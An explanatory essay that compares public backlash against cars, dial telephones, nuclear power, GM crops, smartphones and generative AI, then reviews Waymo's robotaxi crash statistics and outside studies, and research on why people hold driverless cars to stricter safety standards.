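Carmakers also tried to influence newspaper coverage. In 1924 their trade association began sending papers blank forms for reporting accidents. It collected the completed forms, decided who had been at fault, and sent statistics back for publication. George Graham, who ran the project, had announced before the first forms came in that pedestrians caused most accidents. By that November Bruce Cobb, a New York traffic magistrate, had noticed that it was fashionable to blame 70 to 90 percent of accidents on jaywalkers, and he suspected a "smoke screen". In five large newspapers that Norton searched, the word "jaywalker" appeared in 124 articles in 1924, compared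 with 119 in all the years up to 1922.

Other historians think the industry had less influence. Scott Bottles, writing about Los Angeles, argued that the public preferred cars to streetcars. The Cincinnati vote can support either view. The dealers spent heavily, but the seven-to-one margin suggests that many people, including some who had signed the petition, did not want cars limited to 25 miles an hour.

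The introduction of cars in America was close to a worst case of a technology coming too fast. Cars spread very quickly, killed children in every large city, and ran against custom and much of the law. Organised opposition followed, as we would expect if speed provokes backlash, but it barely slowed their spread. It is also unclear whether people objected to the pace. Newspapers were attacking "joy riders" by 1909, when cars were still rare, and the anger grew along with the deaths. A slower build-up to 23 million cars might have produced the same anger later. It might also have given cities time to build crossings and teach people to drive, so that fewer people died along the way.

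The public came to accept cars partly because it had time to get used to them, but also because the car industry paid to change people's minds. Pedestrians gave up most of what they had been defending. Federal safety standards for the cars themselves came much later. Congress gave the government power to set them in 1966, the year after Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed*, and they changed how companies built cars without limiting how many they sold.

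Robotaxi companies would find it hard to repeat the car industry's success. By 1923 millions of voters owned a car or hoped to, and they would have lost something if speed governors had been required. Someone who takes a robotaxi twice a month would lose much less from restrictions on them. The motor clubs could also blame bad drivers as well as careless pedestrians, and the American Automobile Association ran a contest for an insulting name for reckless motorists (the winner was "flivverboob"). A robotaxi company can't blame the driver of its car, because its own system does the driving.

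### The telephone exchange

Until the 1920s, most Americans made calls through an operator, nearly always a young woman, who plugged a wire into a switchboard. Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented a mechanical switch in 1889. AT&T, which ran most of the country's telephones through its Bell companies, installed its first dial system in Norfolk, Virginia, in 1919. By 1930, 32 percent of Bell telephones had dials, and by 1940 60 percent did. The last exchange, on Santa Catalina Island in California, changed over in 1978.

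*Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) traces AT&T's delay in replacing telephone operators with dial systems to the way the company worked. AT&T was not trying to spare its operators or the public. Operators monitored calls, wrote the billing tickets and helped people who were lost, so replacing them meant changing almost everything else. For instance, callers had always asked for an exchange by name, so AT&T could not use dials in big cities until someone thought of putting letters next to the numbers. Even then, dial systems saved money only in large places, and the rest of the country had to wait for cheaper equipment or more subscribers.

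For an operator, though, the change was sudden. The company prepared for two or three years and then switched a whole small city to dial within minutes. Feigenbaum and Gross identified 688 American cities where this had happened by April 1940. In a second study, *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024), they found that the number of young operators in a city immediately fell by 50 to 80 percent.

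They then followed more than 27,000 operators from one census to the next, using family trees that genealogists had posted online, because most of the women had changed their names when they married. They compared operators in cities that had switched with operators in cities that hadn't, and with similar working women nearby. Ten years later, the women who had been over 25 were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working at all. Among women of all ages who still had jobs, about one in ten had moved to a lower-paid occupation because of the change.

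Girls who grew up later in the same cities did much better. They were as likely to find work as the young women before them, mainly as secretaries or in restaurants, and Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign that wages had dropped. Many of the new secretaries worked in industries that had not employed any before. But fewer new jobs appeared in cities that depended on factories and in places hit hard by the Depression.

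Normal turnover probably explains part of the pattern. As many as 40 percent of operators left each year, so a company that stopped hiring could lose nearly two thirds of them in two years without dismissing anyone. Those who remained would mostly be older women who had made a career of the job, and they lost the most.

The resistance was mild and does not seem to have delayed AT&T. Newspapers reported the job losses each time a city switched, government agencies wrote reports, and Congress eventually held hearings where union representatives faced AT&T's executives. In 1930 the US Senate voted to remove the dial telephones from its own offices, but then settled for letting each senator choose.

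The change took 59 years overall and met almost no backlash, but this is weaker evidence for going slowly than it seems, because the operators in each city lost their jobs abruptly. If sudden local losses were enough to stop a technology, AT&T should have run into trouble in some of those 688 cities. The operators were in a poor position to cause trouble because company unions had replaced their independent ones in the early 1920s, most operators expected to leave within a few years, and callers still got their calls through.

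### Nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island

Barkenbus cites nuclear power and genetically modified crops as two examples of what happens when promoters rush a technology. Both met a lasting backlash, but speed's role in it is harder to establish.

Orders for American nuclear reactors grew quickly. The first full-scale civilian plant opened in 1957, and in 1973 alone power companies ordered about 40 reactors. On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It released little radiation, and researchers have found no clear effect on local people's health, but well over 100,000 people fled. The regulator stopped issuing new licences for about a year, and companies ordered no more reactors for three decades.

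Orders for new American reactors had collapsed years before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, so the accident alone doesn't explain the industry's decline. After the oil crisis of 1973, demand for electricity grew much more slowly than the companies had forecast, interest rates rose, and reactors cost far more than planned. Companies eventually cancelled nearly every reactor they had ordered after 1973. Opposition had also started before the accident. California barred new plants in 1976 until the government found a way to dispose of the waste, and the following year police arrested more than 1,400 protesters at Seabrook in New Hampshire. The accident led to stricter rules and made unfinished plants more expensive, but companies still completed dozens of them, and the number of working reactors rose from about 70 in 1979 to 112 in 1990.

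France expanded nuclear power much faster. In 1974 its government decided to build reactors as quickly as it could, and nuclear power's share of French electricity rose from about 8 percent that year to about 75 percent in 1990. People protested there too. A demonstrator died at Creys-Malville in 1977, and in 1981 a new government cancelled a planned plant at Plogoff in Brittany after years of local resistance. But the programme as a whole went ahead. A central government and a single state-owned power company made the decisions, and local opponents had few ways to block them through the courts or elections. Cheap domestic power also mattered more in a country with little oil or coal.

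The German government decided to close the country's nuclear reactors after the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011, and the last three closed in 2023. Germany had connected its last new reactor in 1989, more than 20 years before that decision, so the closures can't have been a response to a pace people found too fast.

### Genetically modified crops in Europe

American farmers took up genetically modified crops quickly. In 1996 they began planting soybeans that could survive a common weedkiller, and they grew them on 17 percent of soybean land in 1997 and 68 percent in 2001. Activists objected, but most shoppers never noticed the change.

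In Europe, the backlash against genetically modified crops came when hardly anyone there had planted them. The first shipments of modified American soybeans arrived in late 1996, unlabelled and mixed with ordinary ones. Earlier that year the British government had admitted that people were probably catching a fatal brain disease from beef that officials had called safe, so people had little reason to trust assurances about food. Environmental groups campaigned against the soybeans, and supermarkets began removing modified ingredients from their own products. The European Union stopped approving new modified crops after October 1998. In June 1999 five governments, led by France, said they would block further approvals until there were rules on labelling and tracing. This halt is called the de facto moratorium because no law imposed it.

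The European Union's de facto moratorium on new genetically modified crops lasted until May 2004, when the European Commission approved a type of sweetcorn. The United States, Canada and Argentina had complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that Europe had delayed approvals without good reason. Winning the case did not get them much of a market for seeds. European farmers still grow little modified maize outside Spain and Portugal. Since 2015 EU countries have been able to opt out of growing approved crops, and more than half have done so.

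So the same crops spread quickly in America with little effective resistance, and were stopped in Europe almost before they had started. If "too fast" means the rate at which farmers planted them, this is the opposite of what the claim implies. Barkenbus could reply that the companies moved too fast for European shoppers, who found the soybeans in their food before anyone had asked them. That is a better argument, but it is about consent, since shipping the unlabelled soybeans at half the speed would still have given shoppers no choice. A purée made from modified tomatoes, which British supermarkets introduced in 1996 with a clear label and a lower price, sold well until the wider row.

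European shoppers also had nothing obvious to gain. The crops made weeds and insects cheaper to control, which helped farmers and seed companies, but the food tasted the same and cost about the same, so even mild worry was enough for people to refuse it.

### Smartphones and generative AI

Smartphones spread faster than cars did and met almost no resistance at first. Apple released the iPhone in 2007. About 35 percent of American adults owned a smartphone in 2011, and 77 percent did by the end of 2016. Makers of cameras, maps and older phones lost much of their business, but their customers were the people buying the new phones. Governments imposed restrictions years after most families had bought smartphones, in response to parents' and teachers' concerns about the effects on children. France banned phones in primary and middle schools in 2018, and Australia barred under-16s from social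 media accounts at the end of 2025.

Generative AI fits less well with the idea that people reject technologies that come too fast, because many people say it is coming too fast and use it anyway. More than a billion people were using it within four years of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) shows that the share of US adults who never used AI in everyday life fell from 51 percent in April 2025 to 38 percent that November, while daily use at work rose from 15 to 23 percent.

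In a September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64 percent of American adults said AI was developing too fast, 27 percent said the pace was about right and 8 percent said it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). In February, 63 percent said "too quickly" in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), and YouGov (2026) found that majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents agreed. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that Americans were using AI more but thinking worse of it.

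Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes may still say AI is developing "too fast" because they fear for their job or think a future system could escape human control. The answers therefore don't show that people want fewer chatbots. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that about eight in ten respondents wanted the government to make protecting workers a priority, and about as many wanted it to keep AI under human control. Ortutay and Sanders interviewed a 58-year-old truck driver from Minnesota who imagined self-driving trucks running on the interstate all day and night.

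Opposition has had more effect on the data centres that AI companies need, which Ortutay and Sanders describe as a prominent issue in major races before the November 2026 elections. It is hard to stop a neighbour from using a chatbot, but a data centre needs land, power and usually a permit, so opponents can fight a particular decision. Robotaxis are more like data centres, because residents can see them and in many places an official can refuse to let them operate.

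AI is also still at an early stage. Farmers had barely begun to buy threshing machines four years after the first one appeared. If voters or governments stop AI in the 2030s, people will probably say that it came too fast, and they may be right. For now, a majority says AI is coming too fast, but it continues to spread.

### Loss, choice and the limits of the comparison

The late Calestous Juma, a Kenyan scholar of innovation at Harvard, studied about 600 years of disputes over new technologies in *Innovation and Its Enemies* (2016), from coffee to genetically modified salmon. He concluded that people resist a technology when they expect to lose something by it, such as income, status or a way of life, and seldom merely because it is new. They may resist even when the loss is imagined or unlikely. He thought resistance was strongest where people saw the benefits going to a few and the risks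 falling on everyone else.

Dairy farmers fought margarine for 80 years, far too long for the speed of its introduction to be the reason. Margarine was a cheap substitute for butter that harmed nobody else, but the farmers had influence in Congress and state legislatures. Congress taxed it from 1886 to 1950. Many states banned makers from colouring it yellow, and a few required them to dye it pink. Wisconsin, a dairy state, allowed yellow margarine only in 1967.

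Juma also described a dispute over lost work that ended in a settlement. In 1942 the American musicians' union stopped its members from making records, because recordings were replacing live bands. The strike against the largest companies lasted more than two years and ended when they agreed to pay into a fund that hired musicians to give free concerts. The companies then went back to making records, with no limit on the number.

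Juma thought speed played some part, because institutions often struggle to keep up with fast-moving technologies and a sudden loss is easier to notice than a gradual one. But his emphasis on perceived loss fits the cases better than speed does. It explains why Europeans blocked a crop they were barely growing, and why a parish near a factory town was less likely to riot over a threshing machine than a parish with no other work. However, almost everyone loses something from any large change, so someone who looks for a perceived loss after a backlash will nearly always find one, and the theory risks explaining everything. The conflict between American pedestrians and motorists in the 1920s is a useful check on it, because the pedestrians lost a great deal, knew it, and were defeated anyway.

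None of these comparisons can isolate the effect of speed. People remember the Swing riots and Three Mile Island because of the trouble, and write fewer histories of technologies that caused none. Feigenbaum and Gross mention antibiotics, vaccines and hybrid maize as technologies that spread quickly without much reorganisation of medicine or farming. A list with more of these would make speed look less dangerous, though a different list could make it look more so. Speed also tends to go with other features that affect opposition. Technologies that people choose for themselves, such as smartphones, can spread fast because they need no permit, which also leaves opponents little to block. A reactor needs approval at every stage, so it is both slower to introduce and easier to stop.

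The cases rule out the simplest version of the claim, that a society will reject any technology that spreads faster than a certain speed. Cars, smartphones and American soybeans all spread very quickly without being rejected. Speed may still make an existing grievance worse by leaving people less time to find other work or agree on new rules. The English parishes come closest to a fair test of this possibility, and a historian might be able to carry out that test if they could date each machine's arrival.

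Robotaxis don't match any one of these technologies. Passengers choose them, as people chose smartphones, but pedestrians have no more say over them than they had over cars in 1920, and taxi drivers stand to lose their income, as the threshers did. Officials can also order robotaxis off the road, which no one could do with 8 million privately owned cars. A company that expands slowly but ignores taxi drivers would leave the most obvious grievance unaddressed.

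## How much safer are driverless cars, and how many lives has that saved so far?

Supporters of driverless cars argue that they injure far fewer people than the cars they replace. Nearly all the evidence comes from one company, Waymo, which publishes a running comparison of its cars with human drivers. The latest release, from September 2026, covers the 271.3 million miles that its cars had driven with nobody at the wheel by the end of June.

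Waymo reports that its cars had 95 percent fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone than it would expect from human drivers on the same streets. That is 55 fewer crashes, or 3 instead of 58. The cars had 82 percent fewer crashes with any injury, which is 841 fewer, or about 180 instead of 1,020. Crashes that injured pedestrians were down 93 percent, those that injured cyclists 86 percent, and those that injured motorcyclists 82 percent. These figures include every crash, whoever was at fault.

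The improvement is greatest at intersections, where Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles instead of 404. They had 2 injury crashes involving no other road user, instead of 72. Eric Teoh, a statistician at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), explains in Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) that the cars don't get drunk or distracted and, as far as he knows, don't speed. The improvement is smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 instead of 169. These make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, and a robotaxi has little control over the driver behind it.

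### How Waymo estimates what human drivers would have done

Waymo's researchers calculate the human benchmark from public records of police-reported crashes and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where the cars operate. They count only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways, where Waymo's cars have driven too few miles for a useful comparison.

The researchers then count vehicles in crashes, which gives a higher number than counting crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi that hits another car after 100 miles has done as badly as each of those drivers, but it would look twice as bad if the researchers compared it with the rate of one crash in 200 miles.

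Police records also miss some crashes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported, so the recorded rate for human drivers is divided by 0.68, which raises it by nearly half. Without this correction, Waymo's 82 percent reduction would still be about 74 percent. The correction isn't applied to the figures for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so those comparisons probably understate Waymo's advantage.

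Finally, they weight the benchmark by where the robotaxis drive. If the cars do a third of their driving downtown, the downtown crash rate makes up a third of the benchmark. This matters because crash rates vary so much from place to place, as Waymo's figures for injury crashes per million miles show:

| City | Miles driven (millions) | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
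| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

Waymo's crash rate is fairly similar across cities. The reduction compared with human drivers looks much bigger in San Francisco than in Los Angeles mainly because the human benchmark is nearly three times as high in San Francisco. The accuracy of a single city's percentage therefore depends heavily on the accuracy of its benchmark.

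For its own cars, Waymo uses the crash reports that a federal order requires operators to file. It counts only crashes in which something hit its car, because police records don't list vehicles that weren't hit. This keeps the comparison with human drivers consistent, but it can leave out harm that a robotaxi causes by being in the wrong place. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right lane. According to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026), an SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people complained of back pain. The comparison excludes this crash because nothing hit the Waymo, and would exclude it anyway because it happened on a freeway.

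The figure for serious injuries is less certain than the others because it is based on only three crashes. The true reduction could be from about 85 to 99 percent. The count could also rise, because Waymo relies on police reports to decide which injuries were serious and leaves a case as "unknown" if the report has not arrived by publication.

### What outside researchers found

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) did the most thorough outside check in *Rise of the machines*, a study for the IIHS, which American car insurers fund. To account for unreported crashes, they removed minor incidents from the robotaxi total instead of adding to the human total. They read operators' accounts of 736 crashes between July 2021 and December 2024 and judged that a reasonable person would have reported about 22 percent of them to the police.

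Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower. Its injury crash rate was 81 percent lower, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

The two sets of estimates match closely overall but differ for San Francisco. Waymo reports a 90 percent reduction there, its best result in any city, while Teoh and colleagues found a reduction of about 76 percent for injury crashes and only 35 percent for all crashes. They compared the robotaxis with drivers across the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo gives more weight to the busy streets where its cars drive most. Waymo's benchmark crash rate for the city is more than five times theirs, and the correction for unreported crashes explains only a small part of the difference. Both methods show that the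 cars are safer, but how much safer they are in San Francisco is still uncertain.

Teoh and colleagues could not confirm the reduction for pedestrians, because their data included only one Waymo crash involving a pedestrian. Three crashes involved cyclists, which is slightly more than expected at the human rate but far too few to support a conclusion. The researchers also had to rely on Waymo for the mileage, and Teoh and Kidd have worked with Waymo's researchers on a checklist for studies of this kind.

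Insurance claims avoid the problem of what counts as a reportable crash. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on a study of 25.3 million miles. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, reports that other people made nine claims against Waymo for damaged property and two for injuries, 88 and 92 percent fewer than for human drivers. The reductions were still 86 and 90 percent when compared with drivers of recent models with modern safety equipment, so Waymo's advantage doesn't come mainly from having newer cars.

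Part of driverless cars' safety advantage comes from carrying fewer people. About half of the Waymo cars in Teoh and colleagues' 64 crashes were empty, with nobody inside to hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) measures this effect across all American operators. Among crashes above a minimum severity, 28 percent of those involving driverless cars injured someone, compared with 66 percent of those involving human drivers. When the driverless car had a passenger, the figure was 44 percent, so empty cars account for about 42 percent of the gap. Waymo replies that crashes that set off an airbag are also down 82 percent, and its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is on board. Empty seats don't explain the fall in pedestrian injuries either.

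Having nobody to injure is a benefit if the robotaxi replaces a car with a driver. If it adds traffic, some of the benefit disappears, and Teoh and colleagues warn that it could reverse. Waymo answers that it would have to increase total driving by more than 80 percent to cause a net increase in crashes. This understates its case, because at 18 percent of the human crash rate, its cars would have to drive more than five miles for every human mile they replaced before crashes increased. But extra driving weakens the claim in a September post by Waymo (2026) that "at least 841 people" had avoided injury. The company assumed that each crash injured one person and that every robotaxi mile replaced a mile driven by a human, although some of its passengers would otherwise have taken a bus or stayed at home.

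### Who causes the crashes that remain?

Understanding AI, a newsletter, reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that involved a driverless Waymo and caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, usually while it was stopped. In another 24, someone ran into it from a different direction. The newsletter found only one case in which a moving Waymo hit another road user and might have been partly to blame, when one struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. Most of Waymo's other possible mistakes involved stopping in a bad place or for too long. One car stayed on a teenager's foot for more than eight minutes after running over it in Arizona.

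The operator supplies these accounts and has an interest in how they read. Jang used a language model to sort crash reports and found that the wording could mislead it. In 26 crashes, the damage showed that the driverless car had hit the other vehicle, but the model classified only seven of them correctly. Jang therefore used the damage records to study rear-end crashes. Other vehicles hit driverless cars from behind about eight times as often as driverless cars hit the vehicle in front. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal. The comparison would make robotaxis look safer than they are if they caused some of these crashes by braking abruptly, but Jang found no sign of this in the data.

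Jang also found that crashes in which one car turns across another's path make up a smaller share of driverless cars' crashes, as do crashes with no other vehicle. The finding about turns is less certain because it depends on the language model having classified the crashes correctly. A smaller share doesn't prove that these crashes happen less often per mile, though Waymo's own figures suggest they do.

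### Does an old record describe today's cars?

Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so a safety figure that covers years of driving may not describe the cars now on the road. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, raised this objection when interviewed for *Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California ban* (Sataua, 2026). Jang makes a similar point about insurance, that a software update can change every car in a fleet at once, whereas the average human driver changes slowly.

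So far the updates don't seem to have made Waymo's cars more dangerous overall. The company drove more than a third of its total distance in the first half of 2026. In March, Waymo (2026) reported 92 percent fewer serious crashes and 82 percent fewer injury crashes. In June, Waymo (2026) put the reductions at 94 and 82 percent, and by September they were 95 and 82 percent. Subtracting the June totals from the September ones gives a reduction in injury crashes of roughly 80 to 86 percent for April to June alone. But a fault that appears only in unusual conditions, such as the freeway construction zones that led California to restrict the cars in November, may not show up in these averages.

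### How many deaths would human drivers have caused?

Deaths are much rarer than injuries. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) puts the national rate for 2025 at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, down from 1.19 in 2024. Over Waymo's distance, that gives

271.3 million miles × 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles ≈ 3 deaths

Newer estimates hardly change the result. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) puts the rate at 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, and the nonprofit National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* puts it at 1.12 for the first half.

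The national rate is only a rough guide. It includes freeways and country roads, and it counts deaths rather than drivers involved, so a two-car crash that kills one person counts once. Teoh and colleagues' data allow a closer comparison. Human drivers in Waymo's cities were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles, not counting freeways. At that rate, they would have been involved in about six fatal crashes over the distance Waymo has driven.

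Waymo does not publish a separate figure for deaths because its cars have not yet driven far enough for a meaningful comparison with human drivers. At least two fatal crashes have involved its driverless cars. In January 2025 a Tesla travelling at about 95 miles an hour hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and a man died, according to Humanoid Liability, a website that tracks such incidents. That September, according to Understanding AI, a motorcycle hit a Waymo from behind as it was pulling into a parking lot. The rider landed in the path of another car and died in hospital. Neither crash appears to have been the Waymo's fault, but both count in a comparison with human drivers because the human figures also include drivers who did nothing wrong.

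Two fatal crashes are fewer than the three or six we might expect, but luck could explain the difference. If Waymo's cars were as deadly as human drivers, the chance of two or fewer fatal crashes would be 42 percent if the expected number was three, and about 6 percent if it was six. A fleet would have to drive roughly 270 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate was below the national one. Waymo's cars have driven that far, but they have been in two fatal crashes.

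So Waymo may have prevented between one and four fatal crashes so far, though the true number could be zero. There is good reason to expect a benefit, because serious and fatal crashes often differ only in speed or where the car was hit. Waymo also simulated past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. But this was the company's own simulation, and both deaths on real roads happened when someone else ran into a Waymo car.

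### How much of American driving do robotaxis do?

Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, or about 64 billion a week. Waymo said in June that its cars were driving more than 4 million miles a week, or about one mile in every 16,000. At the national rate, human drivers driving that much would cause about two deaths a year, so the current fleet could save only about two lives a year even if no Waymo were ever involved in a fatal crash.

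American road deaths fell by about 2,600 between 2024 and 2025, but robotaxis can account for almost none of that drop. Their effect on injuries is easier to see. Waymo estimates that its cars prevent about thirteen injury crashes a week and one serious crash every eight days. If each car in the planned fleet of 20,000 drove as much as those in today's fleet, the cars would still do only about 0.03 percent of American driving. Nearly all the potential to save lives is therefore in driving that robotaxis do not yet do.

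Some of that driving will be in conditions that the record doesn't cover. The published comparison includes five of Waymo's 15 metropolitan areas, none with much snow. The cars use only urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Freeways accounted for 22 percent of human drivers' police-reported crashes in the cities that Teoh and colleagues studied. Jang's insurance study examines how well results in one city predict those in another. Jang estimates that a company would need to operate in about twelve cities before researchers could tell whether matching a new city with similar ones improves the prediction.

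### What is known about other companies' cars?

American operators have to report crashes but not how far they drive. Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) concludes that the other companies' crash rates can't be known. Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, had 41 driverless crashes serious enough to count under Teoh and colleagues' test, and Waymo had 64. Without Cruise's mileage, these totals don't show which company's cars crashed less often per mile.

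Tesla's safety is even harder to judge, because the company removes almost all the important details from its crash reports, including the description of what happened, and its fleet was much smaller than Waymo's. It reported two injury crashes in July 2025 and none between August and mid-March 2026. By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers in Austin, where Tesla runs its service, have about one injury crash every 300,000 miles, so a small fleet could easily go months without one even if it were no safer than human drivers.

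In the same period, Amazon's Zoox reported five crashes with injuries, some with a test driver on board. May Mobility, which runs services in several smaller American cities, reported two. In one of these, the safety driver fell asleep with a hand on the steering wheel, which stopped the car from steering itself, and it hit a fire hydrant.

China has a service on a similar scale to Waymo's but no public crash data. Baidu's Apollo Go said in February 2026 that it had driven more than 118 million miles without a driver. Steven Shladover, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Understanding AI that government censors remove posts about driverless cars that crash or run into trouble.

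Waymo's record can't fill these gaps, because each company uses its own software and decides in its own way when a car is ready to drive alone. In Jang's data, the other American operators' cars also seemed to hit the vehicle in front less often than they were hit from behind, but there were few such crashes, and most of the cars in that group were Cruise's. A company could also have the same mix of crashes as Waymo but ten times as many per mile. Teoh and colleagues want the federal government to require every operator to report its mileage by month and place, and whether anyone was supervising the car.

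## Why do people hold machines to a stricter standard than human drivers?

Waymo's cars injure far fewer people than human drivers would on the same streets, but many people say they would refuse a driverless car that was only as safe as a human driver, or even somewhat safer. Psychologists have tried to measure how much more safety people want from a machine, and to explain why. Some of their explanations come from research that began in the 1960s on nuclear power and other hazards.

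### Voluntary, dreaded and unfamiliar risks

In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr used accident statistics to estimate how much risk society accepted. He assumed that people had found, through trial and error, a tolerable balance between the dangers and benefits of each established technology. He compared deaths per hour of exposure and concluded that, for similar benefits, people accept about 1,000 times as much risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, as from dangers that others impose on them.

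Critics who reworked his figures in the 1970s found that the result depended a good deal on the assumptions. His method also treats any risk people put up with as acceptable to them, but someone who needs a car to get to work may think the roads are far too dangerous. His result also does not clearly count against driverless cars, because their passengers choose to ride and pedestrians have no more say over human drivers than over robotaxis.

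In 1978, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and their colleagues asked 76 people in Oregon to rate 30 activities and technologies on qualities such as how new and how controllable they were. Slovic later grouped these qualities under two headings. People dread a hazard when it seems uncontrollable, involuntary or potentially catastrophic. They also worry about hazards that are unfamiliar and that science seems to understand poorly. Nuclear power scored high on both counts and ordinary driving much lower. Other researchers repeated the study nearly forty years later and found almost the same ranking of hazards, but dread mattered more than before. A driverless car is unfamiliar and takes control away from the people inside it, so this research suggests that people will worry more about it than about an equally dangerous ordinary car.

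Slovic also argued that people respond to what an accident seems to reveal. A train crash can kill many people without causing much public alarm, because everyone understands trains. A small accident at a nuclear reactor can frighten a whole country if it suggests that the experts don't know what they are doing. In 1988 Roger Kasperson, Slovic and several colleagues developed this idea into a theory called the social amplification of risk. In this theory, journalists, campaigners and officials pick out an event and interpret it. People who hear about it avoid the product or demand new rules, which hurts companies that had nothing to do with the accident and leads to more news coverage.

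The process can also work in reverse, which may be why the daily road deaths that Barkenbus described cause so little alarm. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) point out in *How safe is safe enough?* that none of the other 37,000 or so American road deaths in 2018 received nearly as much attention as that of the pedestrian killed by Uber's test car. The theory describes such episodes well but is much less useful for predicting which accident will trigger one.

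### How much safer do people want the cars to be?

*How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019) surveyed 499 people in China to measure how much stricter the standard for machines is. *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers* (Liu, Wang and Vincent) added 549 people in South Korea and analysed both groups together. Interviewers approached people in parks, shopping malls and bus stations, and asked each about only one kind of car, human-driven or driverless. Participants saw a list of risks, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people, and said whether they could accept each one.

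Fewer people accept a risk as it becomes more common, and the answers fitted a simple equation:

share of people who accept the risk = a − b × log(deaths per person per year)

Liu and colleagues estimated a and b separately for the two kinds of car. They could then choose a share, such as half of all participants, and calculate how rare deaths would have to be for that many people to accept each kind. Half of the Koreans would accept 1 death a year per 100,000 people from human-driven cars, but only 0.22 from driverless ones, so driverless cars would have to be about 4.5 times as safe. The researchers repeated this for shares from 30 to 80 percent and averaged the results:

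| Harm | China | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 3.5 times as safe | 3.5 times as safe |
| Injury | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| Death | 4.7 | 5.5 |

The common claim that people want driverless cars to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones comes from these results. No participant stated that ratio, because none compared the two kinds of car. The ratio is also less precise than it looks. The eight death rates on the list ranged from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 million, each on average nearly four times as rare as the one before, so the whole difference between human drivers and machines is little more than one step down the list.

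The same answers show that people live with far more risk than they say they would accept. South Korea's actual death rate was 8.5 per 100,000, more than eight times what half the participants would accept from human drivers. In China the rate was about 90 times the acceptable one. If governments enforced these standards, they would have to ban human drivers too.

Liu and colleagues then tested whether people would treat equally safe human and machine drivers differently. They asked 273 South Korean students to imagine a taxi with the average safety record of all human drivers. Some read that a person was driving and others that the taxi drove itself. Willingness to ride, on a scale from 1 to 10, averaged 6.1 for the human driver and 4.6 for the machine. Students were also more afraid of the driverless taxi and trusted it less. Lower trust accounted statistically for their lower acceptance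 of the risk, while fear was the larger factor in their reluctance to ride. An earlier experiment with 292 Chinese students had given the same result for trust.

Another 120 South Koreans read about a driverless taxi that was five times as safe. Their willingness to ride averaged 5.6, close enough to the human driver's score that the difference could be due to chance, though they were still more afraid of the driverless taxi. Liu and colleagues thought this confirmed their four-to-five figure. The result suggests that five times as safe may be enough, but they didn't test a taxi that was two or three times as safe, so a smaller improvement might also have been enough.

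By these numbers, Waymo has already met the standard for injuries, since 82 percent fewer injury crashes makes its cars about five and a half times as safe. Whether it meets the standard for deaths is still unknown. This record can affect what people accept only if they hear about it and believe it.

### Confidence in one's own driving, and distrust of machines

A passenger who drives well has less to gain from a safer car, and most people think they drive well. Shariff and colleagues surveyed 1,745 Americans and asked what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. The median answer was 66 percent. Those who rated their own driving most highly also wanted the safest driverless cars. Only 11 percent of respondents would ride in one that was 10 percent safer than the average driver.

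Some of this confidence may be justified. Drunk and reckless drivers push up the average crash rate, so most people can be safer than average. But only half of drivers can be safer than the median driver, and in a second survey, of 896 people, the typical respondent claimed to be safer than 76 percent of American drivers.

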